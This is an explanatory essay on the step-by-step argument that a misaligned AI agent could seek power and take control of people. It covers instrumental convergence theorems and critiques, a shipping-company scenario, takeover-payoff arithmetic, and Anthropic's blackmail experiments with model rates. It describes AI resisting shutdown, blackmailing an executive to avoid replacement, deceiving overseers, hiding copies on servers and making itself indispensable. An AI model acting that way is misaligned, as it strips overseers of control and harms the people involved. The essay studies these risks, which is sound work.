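# How a more intelligent AI could come to control people: the argument step by step

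## What is the argument, from a capable program to control over people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a contract, writing software or planning a delivery route. Since the field's early years, some people close to it have asked what would happen if programs became better at such work than people. One answer, which has grown into a step-by-step argument, is that an AI system more capable than people could gain control over them, partly by getting people to work for it, and could keep that control permanently.

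Researchers use "takeover" to mean that an AI system or group of systems gains control over people by its own action and against their will. The classic argument is about takeover. The term does not cover gradual disempowerment, a slower route in which people hand over one decision after another until they have little left to decide.

### The terms

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to reach goals across many domains, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines it roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and kindness. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, think "supercapability" might be a better label, since the argument only requires an AI to be very good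 at tasks that help it gain power.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, rather than only answering questions. For example, a program that books lorries, watches the weather and rebooks when a road closes is an agent, while one that only prints a map is not. Saying that such a program "has a goal" is mostly a claim about how to predict its behaviour. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses human planning as the model, as when a traveller consults a picture of the world and picks the actions that lead where she wants to go. A machine counts as a planner if it works similarly enough for people to predict its behaviour on the same basis. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, meets this test, but a thermostat does not.

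A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Passing a driving test is an instrumental goal for most people, who want the licence so that they can take a job or a trip. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through other people, so money, computers, legal authority and a loyal staff are all forms of it.

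A misaligned system has, or acts on, goals that its makers did not intend. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that trades shares. If it misjudges a share while trying to make money, it is incompetent rather than misaligned. Misaligned behaviour looks competent but has the wrong aim. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

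### The seven steps

1. Capability. Companies build AI systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power in today's world, such as research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Customers will pay most for systems that do whole jobs, which leads to step 2.
2. Goals. The companies therefore build agents, which pursue an outcome over many steps with little supervision. An agent needs something to aim at, and its makers have to get that aim into it.
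3. Mismatch. The methods for doing so are imprecise, and some agents end up with a goal that differs from the intended one. In a weak agent the difference costs little. A very capable agent pursues the wrong goal well.
4. Power. For nearly any goal, an agent gets further with more money, computers and influence, and gets nowhere once someone switches it off. A misaligned agent therefore has a reason to gain power and to prevent correction, even if nobody gave it that aim. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, and philosophers dispute how far it holds.
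5. Human hands. Software cannot pour concrete or carry a crate, so the agent gets people to act for it, by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. These human workers may or may not know who set their task. Through them the agent gains a hold on the physical world, where people would have to stop it.
6. Failed resistance. Some people notice and try to stop the agent. They fail, because they act too late, or disagree among themselves, or depend on the very system they would have to shut down.
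7. Lasting control. An agent that has survived one such attempt can use its position to prevent the next, and people do not get control back.

Each step assumes the ones before it, so one false step is enough to stop the argument.

Step 3, mismatch, can arise because developers mostly do not write down an agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, a central technique of current AI, they let a system attempt a task many times, score each attempt with a numerical reward and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. Bales and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. First, the reward may not match what the developers intended. One program, rewarded for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, learnt to steer in circles that kept collecting points and never won the race. Second, the reward may be sound, but the system may learn behaviour that suits only the situations it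 was trained in. Another program learnt to gather virtual apples and to pick up shields against monsters, and it went on picking up shields in places that had no monsters. These toy cases show that mismatch happens, but not whether it would persist under the far more careful training that a company would presumably give a system it meant to put in charge of something.

### A shipping company

In a hypothetical example, a shipping company puts an AI agent in charge of its business, and the board tells the agent to raise the yearly profit.

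The agent prices freight, plans routes and negotiates contracts better than any manager the company could hire (step 1, capability). It works towards the profit figure for months at a time, and the board checks on it once a quarter (step 2, goals). The directors wanted profit from honest trade under their own control, but training has given the agent little aim beyond raising the figure in the accounts (step 3, mismatch). That figure grows faster if the agent controls more cash and ships, and may stop growing if the directors install a more cautious program, so the agent plans to buy up rivals and make itself hard to replace (step 4, power). It hires lawyers, dock crews and lobbyists, most of whom think it is an ordinary employer (step 5, human hands). When the directors vote to remove it, they discover that it runs the payroll and port bookings and holds the only complete records, and that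 the technicians who could disconnect it would lose their income by doing so (step 6, failed resistance). Over the following years, the firms and governments that use its ships come to depend on it in the same way, until nobody can overrule it (step 7, lasting control).

The story is an illustration, not a forecast. Its last sentence goes from a shipping company to all of humanity without justifying that large step. To justify it, an advocate would need either a much more capable agent or many such agents in many companies. Carlsmith allows for many agents by adding up the power they all gain.

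The manager doesn't have to be a single program either. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive assembled from parts: one predicts what a plan would do to long-term earnings, another generates plans, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks. The assembled system pursues profit even though no single part does. The shipping company lacks the part that predicts the judges' verdict. If developers could make such a part reliable, even on plans that no human judge had thought of, the argument would fail at step 3.

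### Where the steps came from

The conclusion that machines could take control is older than most of the arguments for it. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the worry to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not explain how the first would lead to the second.

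The mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) addresses step 1. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

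By 1970 Good had also described an early version of steps 5 and 6. Some people proposed keeping a hand on the power switch. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good replied that the machine could get around this by giving advice on staffing. It could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and select older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots.

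The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro contributed most to step 4. In a March 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, unless its designers were very careful. He later summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) by noting that a robot doesn't play chess when it is off.

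Bostrom then separated two claims that earlier writers had treated as one. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a system far more intelligent than people might have no goal except calculating the decimals of pi. This supports step 3, because it means we can't count on intelligence alone to make a machine benevolent. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't show how hard it would be to give a machine a decent goal. The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is a general form of step 4. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. The philosopher Gallow has since used decision theory to test that conclusion and, according to Bales and colleagues, reached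 a mixed verdict.

Carlsmith wrote the argument out as six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before. The first premise refers to systems with "strategic awareness", which means that their models of the world are good enough to predict, for example, what would happen if they tried to stop people from turning them off.

| Carlsmith's premise | Steps of the chain |
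|---|---|
| It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 1 capability, 2 goals |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 2 goals |
| It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 3 mismatch, 4 power |
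| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them | 4 power |
| Some of this power-seeking will scale to the point of permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity | 6 failed resistance, 7 lasting control |
| This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | none |

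The two versions differ in places. Carlsmith's last premise is a value judgement, which a reader could deny while accepting all seven steps. Carlsmith has no separate premise for step 5, human hands, and only lists persuasion and manipulation among the advanced capabilities. Making it a separate step raises the question of why people would go along, which the premises don't address. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits the premises similarly and makes power-seeking a separate claim.

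Carlsmith puts power at the centre of the argument because a misaligned agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. Other failures are passive, such as a reactor meltdown, where the contamination does terrible damage and is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

### Steps 1 and 2 in late 2026

People have less reason to dispute the first two steps than they had when Carlsmith wrote. In 2021 it was still plausible that an automated economy would run mainly on narrow systems without plans of their own, and Carlsmith gave several reasons to take that possibility seriously. Developers have since deliberately built agents that finish long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability as a time horizon, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the system completes half of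 the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, although the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June METR (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tests by then included much longer tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Anthropic already relies on its agents for its own work, and the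 same article mentions a METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there.

No system is yet better than the best people at strategy or research as a whole, as the full form of step 1 requires. AI has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. METR (2026) also judged it unlikely that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, though it called the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

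In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability, by a factor of 33 at one company and 41 at the other. If that is right, step 1 will come later than the extrapolations imply, perhaps by years. It gives much less reason to think that the step will never come, and Naam too calls AI's real-world abilities impressive.

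### What the argument can do without

None of the seven steps requires a conscious machine. Bales and colleagues state that the argument does not assume AI systems will become conscious, turn into persons or acquire humanlike beliefs and desires. Bostrom objects to Omohundro's use of "drives" for instrumental goals because the word suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them. An AI agent could likewise seek money or avoid a shutdown without an inner urge to do so.

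The AI doesn't have to hate people either. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine hates no one, and would cooperate with people for as long as that yielded the most digits. It would stop cooperating if it expected to get more digits by getting rid of them. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require an extremely sudden leap in ability or a single system that dominates all the others, though many readers associate both with the subject.

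In step 5, people do the work that robots do in films. Bales and colleagues mention a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which could spend money on hiring research assistants. Similarly, the shipping agent doesn't need robotic arms as long as dock crews will load its ships for a wage.

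## Why would a program seek power that nobody told it to seek?

In the shipping example, the board never told its agent to buy up rivals or to make itself hard to replace. Both plans followed from the goal the agent had acquired in training and from its skill at working out what would serve that goal. Step 3 (mismatch) covers where the goal comes from, and step 4 (power) covers why it leads to such plans. Engineers have many small examples of step 3, but step 4 rests mostly on reasoning, which philosophers have recently criticized on several grounds.

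### How training can leave a system with the wrong goal

The boat that circled for points instead of racing is a case of what researchers call reward misspecification. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of step 4, mentions an agent that researchers rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants in view. The agent learnt to put a bucket over its head, so it saw no dry plants and stopped watering. More training on the same reward would not have helped, because the agent was already scoring perfectly.

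A sound reward can also produce a wrong goal if the training situations are too narrow. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, an agent had to open chests with keys. Because it needed keys to open chests, it would have behaved much the same in training whether it valued keys or opened chests. When the researchers moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This kind of failure could be worse in a very capable system, because developers can't easily test the most important situation, in which the system really could take control.

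Thorstad accepts that both things happen but doubts that they happen badly enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. For the argument to hold, a system must give either far too little weight to people losing control or so much weight to another goal that it outweighs that loss. Thorstad finds no example of misgeneralization that comes close to this, and notes that many of the examples involve very simple programs.

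Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions too well to make the classic mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that sets out to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by now an old model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and asked whether it would induce the tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

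That is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to follow orders literally because it can't grasp what the speaker meant, but it is much weaker evidence about the machine's goals. A fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong, and a model trained to give acceptable answers would presumably give this one whatever it later did with real tools and a real budget. Thorstad grants that advanced systems are hard to interpret, and that a system with a bad goal might have a reason to hide it. So step 3 is well supported if it claims only that some mismatch will occur. Nobody has shown that the mismatch will be large, and step 4 requires a fairly large one.

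### Why different goals call for the same means

In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's final goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources.

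A program that calculates pi, one that runs ships and one that makes paperclips all have the same reasons to stay in operation and gather resources, which are given under step 4. The reason to keep the same goal is less obvious, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, explains it with the paperclip maker. If someone rewrote that program so that its goal was to have as few paperclips as possible, the world would probably end up with fewer paperclips. That would be a worse outcome under the program's current goal, so the program has a reason to prevent the rewrite. Tarsney points out that most of the items on lists of such shared subgoals are forms of power or ways of getting it.

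It is doubtful that a program would seek power just because power would be useful to it. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and he might fail. If "power" means being able to reach your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful. But Gallow notes that birthday candles you could have without giving anything up are useful in the same sense, and nobody predicts that robots will seek them.

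Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue power to the point where, if they succeed, people permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Nearly everyone accepts the claim that power would help. The argument depends on the claim about catastrophe, but Thorstad argues that its defenders mostly argue for the weaker claims. He writes that money would help him too, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their own work on the subject, are sympathetic to this point. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may give some weight to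 the welfare of people elsewhere. They consider it an open question how strong the convergence argument is.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about one item on Bostrom's list, staying in operation. This is useful for most goals, but it takes substantial further assumptions to conclude that machines will resist shutdown with catastrophic results. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that accounts of convergence tend to assume a system with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as people have no such goal. The objection matters because people are usually held back by a competing concern, as in Thorstad's bank example. It doesn't refute the thesis, since a company could well train an agent on a single metric, as the shipping company did.

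### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to replace this informal reasoning with a proof. A small case shows the idea.

Suppose a system has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single end state, in which the system is switched off for good. The second leads to a junction, from which the system can go on to any one of three other end states. Only the end states have any value for the system. We don't know what it values, so we draw each end state's value at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, so a system that always chooses the best will avoid being switched off three times out of four. If the second door led to 99 end states instead of three, the system would avoid being switched off 99 times out of 100.

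Nobody gave this system a wish to survive. The off state does badly only because it is one state competing against several.

The theorem holds without the random draw. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest value falls on the off state in 6 of them and on a state behind the open door in the other 18. "Most" in the theorem refers to a count of this kind. Roughly, if the futures behind one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures behind another, at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the first choice as favour the second.

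Turner and colleagues also define power. For a state s, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count, Thorstad gives their definition as:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the total reward the best plan would collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the definition subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the goals the system might have. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. In the small case, if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and end states last forever, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction behind the open door has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

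The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the reward depends only on the state, that the system finds the best possible plan, and that one set of futures contains a copy of the other. Most importantly, the count treats every rearrangement of the values alike, as if training were equally likely to produce each one. Such results show that behaviour we would call power-seeking can be the best plan for a system that places no value on power itself, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) concludes that they don't show that trained systems must seek power.

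Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the worry about power-seeking, a 2022 result by Turner and Tadepalli covers a wider class of decision rules, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered goals compatible with a system's training. Clark notes that the 2022 result still describes tendencies across a space of goals, not the behaviour of a fixed agent.

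Thorstad objects to this way of counting. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where a system can only do things like count sheep, and from which it can never return. In the small case, putting nine such states behind the off door would be enough to reverse the odds. Nine of the twelve end states would then be in Dreamland, so the best one would be there three times out of four. If the count is reliable, we can make a system safe by adding enough harmless states. One could reply that any sensible system would value the nine states alike because they are practically the same, but then counting states wasn't justified in the original case either.

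Thorstad also objects that a real system acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Faced with an old lady at a crossing, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values over those four outcomes would make him a criminal, but that is very little evidence of how likely he was to become one. Carlsmith (2024) makes much the same concession in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, using a comparison he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect that a given car won't start. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select a system's goals as reliably as a factory assembles cars.

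Finally, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also suggest that such systems would gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they label this a conjecture. I would not use any of these counts to estimate the probability of step 4. They are more useful as an answer to people who think a machine would need an instinct for self-preservation before it could resist being switched off.

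### What a goal drawn at random would favour

Gallow concedes more to the argument than Thorstad does. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, assumes that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what decision theory predicts it will do. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, decision theory makes no prediction, because random desires are equally likely to favour either act.

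When Sia has more options, or when its choices lead to further choices, it is somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to pick acts that allow more choices later. Gallow illustrates the third bias with a game that offers a different prize each day. Sia can either take today's prize and end the game or wait. It will probably wait, because today's prize is the better choice only if Sia wants it more than every later prize. The system in the small case took the open door for the same reason.

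But the bias towards having more choices later can lead Sia to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, the bias makes Sia likely to play. The biases can also favour different plans. Gallow explained in reply to a critic that power-seeking plans are more likely to be chosen because there are more of them, but less likely because they are less predictable, and that he has no idea which effect would win in a given decision. Even when a bias makes a choice more likely, the choice can still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains grains of truth but is mostly false.

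Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney finds more support for the thesis. He compares positions by the sets of gambles they make available, where a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the possibilities in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. With some idealization, survival usually offers everything shutdown does and more, because an agent that is still running can always do nothing and get whatever it would have got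 by being off.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position has more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here with four outcomes. One position, the shield, lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another, the boost, lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better with the shield, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better with the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. The better position depends on the agent's goal, so an observer who doesn't know the goal can't predict the choice.

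The difficulty disappears with absolute power, which means being able to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position can be better for an agent that maximizes its expected result, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and less about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and trying is dangerous. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

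Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on random goals or on how likely a goal is to arise. Nearly any goal takes time to achieve, so an agent that treats its goal as settled is less likely to achieve it if someone may switch the agent off or change the goal first. Clark extends the point to an agent that correctly wanted human welfare. It would have no reason to kill anyone, but it could still have a reason to make sure that people never used their power to overrule it, and it might do this without harming anybody.

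Clark says this holds only if the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that is unsure of its goal, and takes an order to stop as information about what it should be doing, may prefer to keep people in charge. Clark also concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its size, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. The agent might remove its overseers, make itself indispensable, or obey, depending on what it would lose by each. I think Clark's reply rebuts the charge that power-seeking is an accident of how philosophers draw goals at random, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's question about degree.

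### When an attempt at takeover would pay

A little arithmetic helps with the question of degree. Let 1 stand for the most that an agent's goal could ever yield, and 0 for nothing. If the agent complies with its owners, it gets a share c. If it attempts a takeover, it gets everything with probability p, and otherwise nothing, because people shut it down. On average the attempt is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

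so the attempt pays only if p is greater than c.

Suppose one shipping agent wants a single company's cargo to arrive on time. Its owners want that too and give it most of what it needs, so c is perhaps 0.9, and a takeover is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 90%. Another agent wants as many ships as possible, but its owners will only ever build a few. If c is 0.1 for this agent, a takeover is worth trying at any chance above 10%. At a 50% chance, only the second agent would attempt a takeover, even though the two could be equally intelligent and total power would help both.

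The thesis of instrumental convergence can therefore be true and still fail to predict a takeover. Like Clark's argument, it gives us a reason to think that c is below 1, but what an agent does depends on how far below 1 it is.

Carlsmith's 2024 essay makes the same comparison more fully, and is partly a correction of his earlier work, which he later said had left the idea of convergence too vague. He lists three groups of conditions that must be true before it is rational for an AI system to seek a takeover.

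The argument first requires a system that can plan and that is acting on a plan in the case at hand, since a system that can plan doesn't always do so. The system must also stick to the plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider a takeover as an option. Agents don't consider every possible means to a goal, and a person asked to fetch a coffee doesn't think about taking over the world to make sure it arrives.

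To seek power, the program must also care, at least in part, about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A program that only has to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from seizing power if that takes longer. Carlsmith regards this requirement as a weak point of the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI would care about the entire future. Companies have some use for agents that plan over years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build agents with no time limit.

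Then the incentives have to favour the attempt. Carlsmith breaks them into five factors, which fit the calculation once it has two more terms.

| Carlsmith's factor | What it measures | In the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How good the best harmless option is for the system | c |
| Ambition | How much it values having taken over | 1 |
| Success probability | How likely it thinks success is | p |
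| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing | i |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How much worse than nothing a failed attempt would be | f |

The attempt now pays only if

p(1 − i) − (1 − p)f > c

If the ship-hoarding agent (c = 0.1) also has a moderate dislike of lying and violence (i = 0.3) and something to lose if it fails (f = 0.5), the chance of success it needs rises from 10% to 50%. For the punctual agent (c = 0.9), the same dislike is enough to rule out seeking power, because even certain success would be worth only 0.7, which is less than 0.9. The numbers are invented, but they show that fairly crude influences on a system's motives could matter a great deal, which is roughly what Carlsmith argues in words.

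The calculation also applies to agents with several goals, so it can accommodate the objection that people don't pursue one thing to the exclusion of everything else. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Conquering the world would make the paperclip a little more secure but would take them away from home for a month, so they would choose to stay home. Whether someone wants power can also depend on how they would have to get it. A person might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but not want it if the only way to take it was to destroy it with nuclear weapons.

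In these terms, the older arguments are a limiting case. Carlsmith thinks that Bostrom's 2014 book and much of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early proponent of the argument, depend on systems being so capable that they could take over very easily and in many different ways. In that case p is close to 1, so fear of failure no longer deters the system. Inhibitions also matter less, because a system with many routes to power can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. The argument then requires only that c be slightly less than 1.

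That is how Bostrom could write about a system that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has. If complying would leave the system 99.9% sure of its paperclip, a takeover with even a 1% risk of failing, and of someone destroying the paperclip, would be a bad idea. Carlsmith thinks many people who are sceptical of the argument don't believe AI will become capable enough to bring p so close to 1, and that they would worry much more if they did. How high p could get depends on what people could do to resist, which a later section covers.

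### Trade instead of conquest

The values of c so far have been guesses, and one objection to step 4 is that they are too low. In the comments under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with odd goals would usually do better by trade. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, grow rich legally, and buy a huge number of them. War would be more wasteful, because everyone with something to lose would resist, including other AI systems whose plans a conquest would upset. If the AI lost, it might be shut down.

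Barnett also argues from history that if powerful agents had a strong general reason to attack anyone who didn't share their values, we would see far more attempts at conquest than we do. He notes that his own values differ from those of nearly everyone else on Earth, yet nobody has violently disempowered him.

One commenter replied that the same considerations applied between Neanderthals and modern humans, and the Neanderthals still died out, largely because of what modern humans did. Barnett answered that the example supports a claim he accepts, that such things can happen and that AI is risky, but that he had been arguing against a stronger claim. Another commenter pointed out that Carlsmith's framework already includes trade as one of the harmless options, so a good opportunity to trade raises c.

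I find this reading of the objection the most useful because it shows when trade would be enough. Trade would suit an agent that wants a limited amount of something money can buy. For an agent that wants all the resources there are, c is only the share of the world's wealth that it could expect to earn in competition with everyone else. Trade offers almost nothing to an agent that wants something people would forbid at any price. The agent must also be legally able to trade for itself. Barnett's version begins with AI systems winning a right to their own earnings, and until they have it, a misaligned agent gets only what its owners allow.

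The historical argument has a similar limit. People are roughly equal in ability, so almost anyone's chance of seizing the world is close to zero, and c only has to exceed that. History has fewer cases of restraint where one side was far stronger and had little use for the other. If AI systems become much more capable than people, p would rise, and people might also have less to offer them in exchange. The objection is therefore strongest for systems of about human ability in a world with many other powerful parties, which is also where Tarsney expects convergence to be least predictive.

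Trade could also leave people with very little, if AI systems lawfully came to own almost everything. Barnett thinks that outcome would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. Others in the same discussion were more worried about it. This outcome would be closer to gradual disempowerment than to the takeover the chain describes.

### How much of step 4 is left

The weaker version of step 4, that nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to want power, has held up fairly well. Gallow disputes parts of it, but Tarsney's results and Clark's reply support it for agents that plan, hold a settled goal and need time to reach it. The stronger version, that such agents will by default try to take control of the world, is not well supported, because it also requires a bad enough mismatch in step 3, weak inhibitions and a high enough chance of success, and no theorem establishes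 any of these. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, therefore treats convergence as a claim that holds only under certain conditions and looks for evidence in what the model writes.

Such evidence will be hard to interpret, because good behaviour from a system that couldn't have taken over is weak evidence about what a more capable successor would do. Suppose the chance of a successful takeover is 5%. The ship-hoarding agent, with c at 0.1, and the punctual agent, with c at 0.9, both comply, so their owners see two obedient programs. If later versions have the same goals but a 50% chance of success, only the punctual agent will still comply.

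On the other hand, people have some influence over every term in the calculation. Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what a system wants from shaping what it is able to do, and notes that societies do both to prevent crime, teaching children that stealing is wrong and also locking the bank. Developers need to get a system's goals only roughly right if they can also keep its chances of a successful takeover low. Keeping those chances low becomes harder as systems become more capable.

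Carlsmith's conditions also apply to acts of power-seeking smaller than an attempt to take over the world, such as copying oneself to another computer, misleading a supervisor or getting in the way of a shutdown. These acts differ in how likely they are to succeed and how much the agent would lose if they failed. Hiding a copy on a spare server might work nine times out of ten, with little lost when it didn't, so an agent could have good reason to do that long before a takeover was worth considering.

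## Do today's AI systems act as that reasoning predicts?

Researchers have tested step 4 (power) mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current AI agents. They give a model a task, set up a situation where an unauthorized act would help with the task, and count how often the model commits the act. Models from every large developer have done so in at least some tests. But the act has nearly always served the current task, and none of the experiments below showed a model gathering power to use long afterwards.

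### The blackmail test

In the best-known experiment, described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), 16 models from several developers each played an assistant that handled a fictional company's email. The assistant was told that its goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was dropping that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the assistant with a system that shared the company's new aims, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the models to threaten Kyle. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model, and 12 of the 16 blackmailed him in more than half of their runs.

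Anthropic then tested the two possible motives separately. In one version, the assistant had no assigned goal and its successor would have the same priorities, so its only motive was to avoid replacement. In another, the assistant was not going to be replaced, but its goal conflicted with the company's, and a supposed rival that shared the assistant's goal asked it for secret blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail, both motives | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaking blueprints, goal conflict only |
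|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When Anthropic removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked the blueprints once. The motives therefore did cause the behaviour.

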